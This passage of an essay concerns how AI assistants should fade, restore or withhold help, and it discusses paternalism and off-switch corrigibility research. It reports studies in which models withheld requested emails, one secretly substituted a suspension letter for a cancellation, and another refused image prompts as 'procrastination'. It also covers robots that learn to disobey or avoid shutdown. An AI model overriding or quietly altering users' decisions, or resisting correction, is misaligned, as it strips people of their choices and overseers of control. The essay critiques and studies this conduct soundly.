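One beginner in four would therefore be working without help after four months, with a 35% chance of getting the next budget right. If the rule requires three successes at each level, the chance of such a run is about 1.5%. Starting with too little help has the same effect as withdrawing it too soon, since a person who fails several times before help arrives may stop trying.

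Withdrawing help from Dana too early is much less serious than a young junco leaving the nest too early, because Dana can return to a higher level of help and the junco can't return to the nest. The harm depends on what goes wrong before then. A designer can reduce it by gradually withdrawing help on a practice budget first, or by having the assistant check the finished budget before any money moves.

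Fading also goes wrong when someone never wanted to learn the task. Some children in Smit and colleagues' experiment asked for more help right after getting some. Hendrick points out that the tutor wanted the child to become independent, while the child wanted to finish quickly. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which an AI only asked school pupils questions, and the pupils went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part.

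If Dana asks the assistant to pay her phone bill, replying with a hint would irritate her and treat her as a student without her agreement. The assistant can ask once whether she wants it to do a task or show her how, and remember her answer for that kind of task. Even if she has chosen to learn, she should still be able to have it do the budget in a month when she is moving house.

One risk of giving help on request is that people use it to avoid every difficult step. In *Help Helps, but only so Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues describe software that commented on how students used its hints. In a classroom study, the comments led students to ask for help more deliberately. Dana's assistant could likewise mention that she has asked for the full answer four months in a row and offer to start with a hint next time, which she can decline.

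### Bringing help back

A designer who thinks of fading as a course that people complete may forget to restore the help. Suppose Dana's grandfather has paid 95 of his last 100 bills correctly, and then an illness leaves him able to pay only half his bills correctly. After ten more bills, he seems to need no help if the assistant looks at his whole record, which is still 91% correct (100 of 110). The problem is clear from his last ten bills, because he paid only five of them correctly.

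The staircase rules respond faster because one failure raises the level. At a 50% success rate, the first failure comes on the second bill on average. False alarms do little harm, since a healthy person who pays 95% of bills correctly would get a general prompt after about one bill in twenty and lose it after three successes. But the assistant has to keep checking the results at level 0, where it no longer helps. It should ask for permission to do this while the person is well and can think about the question calmly.

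Increasing help one level at a time can be too slow after something sudden, such as a stroke, because the grandfather might miss four payments before he got full help. The assistant could offer the highest level after two failures in a row. For someone who still pays 95% of bills correctly, the chance of getting any two given bills wrong is 1 in 400. For someone who has fallen to 35%, it is about 42%. The assistant should offer the extra help rather than impose it, because the person may have missed both bills while on holiday.

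If he recovers, the same rule withdraws the help again. If his decline is gradual and permanent, the level of help slowly rises. If the levels help him as much as they help Dana, the rule that waits for three successes moves him from about level 0 to about level 2 as his unaided success falls from 80% to 50%, so he keeps doing the parts he can still manage. Under a rule that could only reduce help, he would make more and more mistakes and get no extra help.

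This argument for restoring help is based on arithmetic, not on trials with people who are ill or ageing. Hou and colleagues' participants were mostly in their early twenties, and their experiment and Asher and colleagues' each lasted a single session. Some older tutoring software does restore help, though. Hou and colleagues describe programs that bring back a worked step when the program's estimate of a student's mastery falls. Wood and Wood, in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, studied 42 pupils aged fourteen and fifteen using an algebra tutor that gave a more detailed hint when a pupil asked again and a less detailed one after a correct step.

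A new task can require more help even when the person hasn't changed. Suppose Dana leaves her job at twenty-six to work freelance. The assistant may have said nothing about her budget for years, and if it relied on her old record, it would stay silent until her first tax bill arrived. It should start again at level 2 or 3 for the parts of budgeting that are new to her. It can stay at level 0 for the parts she already knows, such as rent and groceries, because explaining them again would get in her way.

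## When the person and the assistant disagree about protection

Dana and her assistant can disagree about protection in two ways. She may want less of it than the assistant would give, as when she asks it to put her $20,000 into one company's shares. Or she may want more help than seems good for her, as when she tells it to keep doing a budget she once wanted to learn to do herself. Trivers expected both disputes in families, where the young want care for longer than their parents want to give it and also resist some of their parents' influence.

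The two disputes raise different moral questions. The assistant takes a choice away from Dana if it blocks the share purchase, but if it declines to do the budget, she can still do it herself or use another app.

### The ethics of overriding a competent adult

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force on a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill defended this harm principle partly because he thought people usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than anyone who might interfere. He also thought that people develop judgment by using it, so someone who lets others choose for them loses that practice even if the choices are good.

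AI weakens the argument from knowledge but not the argument from practice. An assistant that has read seven years of Dana's bank statements may know her finances better than she does, although it can't tell how much she would mind losing the money.

Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Dana's shares are like the risky bridge, because they might do well and only she can judge whether the chance is worth taking.

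The philosopher Joel Feinberg built his defence of soft paternalism on cases like the man at the bridge. He argued that others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice isn't voluntary enough, or while they find out whether it is. On this view, the assistant could hold Dana's order while it checks that she knows she could lose most of the money and that nobody is pressing her to buy. If both are true, it has to place the order.

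Feinberg also thought that riskier or less reversible choices should be more clearly voluntary. This is sensible, but an overprotective carer could exploit it by judging every large decision not voluntary enough. A designer can guard against that by fixing in advance the questions the assistant uses to judge whether a choice is voluntary, so that it can't add more after hearing the answers.

Gerald Dworkin defended a limited form of hard paternalism in a 1972 essay. He argued that rational people would agree in advance to some interference as insurance against their own weakness, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. He also said that whoever interferes must show how serious and likely the harm is, and must choose the method that restricts the person least. The weakness is that the carer usually decides what the person would have agreed to. An assistant that thinks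 nobody sensible would buy the shares will conclude that a sensible Dana would have agreed to a veto. The assistant can avoid guessing by asking her months earlier, when she isn't excited about any company.

None of these three views allows the assistant to block the purchase merely because it is a better investor than Dana. Mill would have it warn her, Feinberg would allow it to pause the purchase, and Dworkin would allow it to block the purchase only if she had agreed to such interference or there was good reason to think she would have.

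### Equal standing and thresholds

Some people object to letting competence affect anyone's authority over their own life at all. If that authority rose smoothly with competence, a person who scored 80 on a test would have more right to run her life than a person who scored 60. Even an accurate test would create ranks of citizens, and real tests are rarely neutral. American states once used literacy tests to stop Black people from voting.

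A threshold avoids most of this problem by giving full authority to everyone who passes it. John Rawls made a similar point about equality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he observed that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre. Similarly, Dana can be a worse investor than her neighbour and have just as much right to make her own investment decisions, including bad ones.

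People below the threshold still lose authority, so its height and who bears the burden of proof matter. A fair threshold would be low and apply to one kind of decision at a time, and adults would be presumed to meet it, as in English capacity law. The assistant can still adjust its help and warnings to the competence of people above the threshold.

### Why a machine would obey someone who makes mistakes

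Computer scientists have studied the related question of when an AI that wants to do what is best for a person should let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know exactly how much the person would value it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

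"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off. The person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so the robot loses nothing by asking. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. But if the robot is certain of what the person wants, waiting is best only if the person never errs.

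A simple version shows how this works when the person does err. Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth 10 units with probability $p$, which is more than a half, and $-10$ otherwise. Acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$ on average. If the person judges correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$10\,[\,pq - (1-p)(1-q)\,] = 10(p+q-1)$$

Waiting for the person's decision is better when the person's chance of judging correctly, $q$, is higher than the robot's confidence in its action, $p$. If the robot is 70% sure, acting is worth 4 units. Waiting is worth 7 units if the person always judges correctly and 5 if the person is right 80% of the time. Once the robot is 95% sure, it no longer has a reason to wait for a person who is right 80% of the time.

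In the original model, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]$ measures how sharply the person's approval rises as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person's approval depends more on the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of the right action and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

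A designer could keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In one set of simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the question to a long series of orders. Their robot uses the orders to learn what the person wants. If it has a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes errs. But it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway, and the person no longer has any independent control over it.

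The robot gains most in the long run from disobeying people who make many mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want. The eventual benefit of disobedience therefore falls as people become more competent. This is a kind of gradual reduction in protection, but it depends on the robot's model being right.

### What happens when the machine's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues tested robots whose model of a person left out something the person cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Suppose Dana wants the shares partly because the company employs half of her home town. If the assistant's model includes only risk and return, her order looks like a mistake however the assistant weighs them. Including too many possible motives is safer, because irrelevant ones make a robot err towards obedience.

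Milli and colleagues also suggest that the robot check its model by obeying the first ten orders and comparing them with the model's predictions. If the orders don't fit the model, the robot infers that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience until their models are much better.

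Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm a robot can do if its own values are wrong. In his example, a programming error gives the robot the wrong values 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the robot does something that loses the person 50 units, however often the person tells it to stop. This lowers the average result by 2.5 units, which is more than the 2 units the person can gain at most in any game. If programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can expect to gain 0.9 units. Even then, a faulty robot might avoid situations in which the order would work.

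This is a strong argument for making "leave it alone" a fixed instruction in Dana's assistant. If the assistant obeys only when it calculates that obeying is best for her, it will ignore her whenever it wrongly calculates that disobeying is better. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach to shutdown. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy a standard list of requirements for correctable AI in every setting, and it ranks safety above the task instead of trading one off against the other.

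People's mistakes are also harder to model than the early work assumed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing an imperfect person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But an AI still has to know which pattern applies. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) report in *Human irrationality* that an AI that treats systematic errors as random can do worse than one that doesn't try to infer preferences at all. If it models the errors correctly, it can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

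The person and the AI also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI checks code that deletes files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the person knows which version is running. If the AI always asks the person, the best average result is 1 unit. If it asks only about new-style code, and runs old-style code without asking because a mistake there does little harm, the average is 1.75. The best policy is therefore for the AI to sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

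Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. Giving the person more information can even make the AI defer less. Even an assistant with access to all of Dana's finances doesn't fully know what she wants, and that may be the most lasting reason for it to ask her.

Even uncertainty about what people want may not be enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences, or might doubt that it would learn their real ones. A guarantee in *Human Control* (2023) holds only if, among other conditions, the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, but people often do ask for them and should be able to.

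### When override would pay

The off-switch models count only the results of a decision, so they place no value on Dana making it herself. Suppose she chooses well with probability $q$ and the assistant with probability $a$. A mistake costs $L$, and deciding for oneself is worth $v$. Override then pays only if

$$(a-q)L > v$$

With $v$ set at 1, the same assistant can reach different answers:

| Assistant chooses well, $a$ | Person chooses well, $q$ | Cost of a mistake, $L$ | $(a-q)L$ | Result |
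|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.4 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 10 | 3.9 | Override |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 100 | 4.0 | Override |

In the top two rows, the assistant overrides the person less as the person becomes more competent. The bottom row shows that high stakes can justify overriding someone who is right 95% of the time.

The assistant's own improvement can lead it to protect a person more as she becomes more capable, as the earlier figures for Dana show. If a mistake costs 10, the left side of the rule is 1.0 when Dana is nineteen, because she is right 60% of the time and the assistant 70%, and the assistant only just defers. At twenty-six, she is right 80% of the time and the assistant 95%, so the left side is 1.5 and the assistant overrides her.

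This has a limit, because no assistant can be right more than 100% of the time. Once $(1-q)L$ is no larger than $v$, Dana keeps the decision however good the assistant becomes. But if the loss from a mistake is 10, she has to be right 90% of the time to reach that point, and if the loss is 100, 99% of the time. A rule based on the gap between person and AI may therefore never taper protection for the decisions that matter most.

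The rule may also be less lenient in practice than it looks. It subtracts $v$ from every decision, on the assumption that someone who can choose only what the assistant approves of isn't really deciding for herself. A designer might instead subtract $v$ only when the assistant vetoes something. In the top row, with two options and independent errors, Dana and the assistant disagree about 5.9% of the time, and the assistant is right in 84% of those disagreements. Each veto then gains 6.8 units on average, before subtracting 1 for the lost autonomy. With this small change in how the designer counts autonomy, the assistant should therefore veto every time they disagree, which leaves Dana no autonomy.

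A fixed standard of sufficient competence does not depend on $a$. If the standard for some kind of decision is being right 75% of the time, Dana fails it at nineteen and passes it at twenty-six, and no new version of the assistant can change that. The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined the distinction between relative and fixed standards in a 1979 article about people with mild intellectual disabilities. If people of average intelligence may restrict them because of a difference in ability, it seems that very gifted people may restrict everyone else for the same reason. One way to avoid that conclusion is to say that a person needs only enough ability for the task, and that having more than enough does not give anyone more authority.

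Wikler also saw that how much ability a person needs depends partly on society, which makes ordinary tasks easier or harder. AI could make this a serious problem. If banks use AI to write more complicated loans, a person who could once understand an ordinary loan may be judged incapable of choosing one, even though their ability hasn't changed. Regulators would then do better to require simpler loans than to take the decision away from more people.

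A fixed standard allows some avoidable mistakes. If Dana is right 80% of the time and the assistant 99%, leaving the decision to her leads to 19 more mistakes per 100 decisions than letting the assistant override her. The assistant can still warn her whenever it disagrees. If she follows half of its correct warnings and half of its mistaken ones, her mistakes fall from 20 per 100 to about 10.5. She gets half the benefit of override and keeps her authority, so the fixed standard is the better rule for an assistant that is still improving.

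### When the person wants more help

Mill's principle protects Dana from interference but doesn't entitle her to anyone's help. Still, refusing help can be paternalistic. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that someone who won't help a friend build shelves because the friend relies on others too much is substituting their own judgment for the friend's. An assistant that won't do Dana's budget "for her own good" does the same, and she may be paying for its services.

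It matters whether the person asked in advance to be refused. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected 118 public reports about how AI systems handled users' wishes. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In another report, a user who had not asked for any such limit requested one last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, called the requests procrastination and refused.

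Answering some requests does harm, even though nobody has authorised the assistant to refuse them. If Dana asks twenty times in an evening whether she has paid the rent, another "yes" may calm her for ten minutes and make her more likely to ask again. The assistant could answer, mention the pattern, and show her where to check for herself.

*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* describes a system for conversations like this. It generates five replies, scores each one, and sends the reply with the highest value of

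$$U = V_{\text{aut}} - Q_{\text{dep}} - 1.25\,Q_{\text{coer}} + 0.35\,V_{\text{sup}}$$

The terms represent support for autonomy, risk of dependency, risk of coercion, and supportiveness. Because risk of coercion has the largest weight, the system shouldn't frighten or shame Dana to end her dependence.

On 200 test conversations, the new system averaged 0.41 on $U$, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. About four-fifths of the gain came from less coercion, while dependency scores barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.30. The same automatic scorers chose the replies and then graded them, so some improvement was almost inevitable. In the only human comparison, one person preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases, which could easily be chance.

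### What developers' rules say, and whether models follow them

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect people's decisions and also to give weight to their long-term wellbeing. Under the constitution, whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

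This is a reasonable standard for Dana's budget, but it has the same weakness as Dworkin's argument. Claude has to judge what she would endorse, and it may be wrong. Using the standard to refuse what she has just asked for is riskier than using it to accept her reliance.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules to balance autonomy with protection. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section on balancing users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. OpenAI meant that revision to cover every reason for refusing a request. When someone is in immediate danger, the Model Spec tells the model to try to prevent the harm by talking to the user, not by acting in the outside world. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Neither company's document makes a competent adult's authority depend on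 how much better the AI's judgment is.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. Askell and colleagues say Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and Anthropic promises to report where it falls short. Yang's experiments show one way models can fall short. Six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about removing an employee. The executive then changed direction and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new decision.

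The models supplied the text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote the text every time, so the request alone did not stop them. The constitution says that Claude can voice its concerns but should then do the work the user's way. In this test, Claude mostly voiced concerns without supplying the text.

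Some resistance may have been reasonable, since the executive gave no reason for a sudden change that affected someone else's job. Resistance is harder to defend in another scenario, where a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision. In 45 cases the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of its 15 runs. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

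Yang then tested how people respond. In a simulated investment, 360 adults publicly backed a start-up, later chose to withdraw, and asked an assistant with scripted replies for a cancellation letter.

| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
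| Openly resisted, citing the person's earlier reasons | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Questioned it by citing the person's top reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Quietly wrote a suspension letter instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

People who got the altered letter didn't rate the assistant as any pushier than people whose assistant obeyed did. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. The assistant overrode people without their knowledge, which is worse than refusing because people can at least object to a refusal.

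The effect of open questioning is harder to judge. Even when the assistant obeyed, 43% of people later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, so many weren't committed to the decision the scenario gave them. Some of those who sent nothing may have welcomed the pause. But people sent far fewer letters when the assistant merely asked permission to give an opinion, so an assistant shouldn't do this before every small task.

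### Treating assistants as fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, who must by law act in another person's interests. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that assistants designed to seem like trusted advisers should meet a similar standard, and that the legal duty could fall on the companies that build them. A fiduciary assistant would act in good faith for the user's benefit, disclose conflicts of interest and protect the user's private information. For example, if payday lenders had funded the assistant's developer, the assistant would have to disclose that funding to anyone who asked it about small-business loans.

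For Dana, the duty of loyalty would be the most useful part. If her bank supplies the assistant and the assistant objects to the shares, she needs to know whether the bank earns more when she buys its own fund. Knowing this would help her judge the objection.

The duty to serve the person's best interests is less clear, because Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include both guardians and doctors, who have very different powers. A guardian can overrule a child, but a doctor can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help. A lawyer also can't settle a case against the client's wishes. An assistant for competent adults should resemble the doctor, with a duty to give honest advice and no power to impose it.

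Erickson accepts that a strict fiduciary duty could threaten autonomy. If someone asks which vape to buy, a fiduciary assistant could explain the risks and still answer. It might refuse more serious requests, depending on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is and whether it affects other people. Erickson doesn't specify exactly when it should refuse, so a fiduciary law would still need something like the threshold to determine when a user's decision is final.

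### Ways to settle a dispute

The assistant should begin by explaining its objection specifically enough for Dana to answer it. If it says "If this company fails, you lose the money you set aside for a deposit" rather than just "This is unwise", she can reply that she no longer wants to buy a flat. Her answer may reveal a motive the assistant had not accounted for. Repeating the reason after she has heard it would pressure her without telling her anything new.

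If a decision is large and hard to reverse, the assistant can also ask her to wait. Suppose one in a hundred transfers of $20,000 involves fraud and a day's delay exposes half of those frauds. The delay saves an average of $100 per transfer, whereas at the same rates, delaying a $30 phone bill saves 15 cents. Waiting can also show how settled a wish is. Still wanting the shares the next morning is slightly better evidence than typing "I'm sure", which takes no effort. The delay needs a fixed end, after which the assistant places the order without another argument, because an open-ended delay can become a refusal.

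Advance instructions let Dana decide when the assistant may resist her. She could tell it to hold any payment above $5,000 to a new recipient for a day, even if she later tells it to hurry. Similarly, gamblers in Britain can use a service called GAMSTOP to block themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel the block early.

Such an instruction lets Dana's earlier judgment override her present one, and the earlier judgment isn't always better. She may have written the instruction before she knew that she would need to pay a builder quickly. The assistant should therefore apply it only to the cases it names, remind her of it once a year, and let her cancel it after the same one-day delay. The delay is needed because a fraudster on the phone could otherwise tell her to cancel the instruction immediately. She should still be able to cancel it so that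 a decision she made at nineteen doesn't bind her for life.

The person needs a way to opt out of protections she never asked for. She should be able to turn off one kind at a time, so that turning off bill reminders doesn't also turn off fraud warnings. Opting out shouldn't make the rest of the service worse, and the assistant shouldn't keep asking her to reconsider. She can't opt out of safeguards that protect other people, since those aren't hers to give up.

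Finally, if an assistant can block something, Dana should be able to appeal to someone else, because the result of asking the same assistant again depends mostly on how long she is willing to persist. A person at the bank could review a blocked transfer within a day, see the assistant's reason, and release the money unless the bank can show that she doesn't understand the choice or that someone is pressuring her. The results of appeals would also show whether the assistant interferes too much. In the earlier example, where Dana is right 95% of the time and the assistant 99%, she is right in about one in six of their disagreements. If people like her appealed every veto and almost none succeeded, the reviewers would probably be deferring to the assistant.
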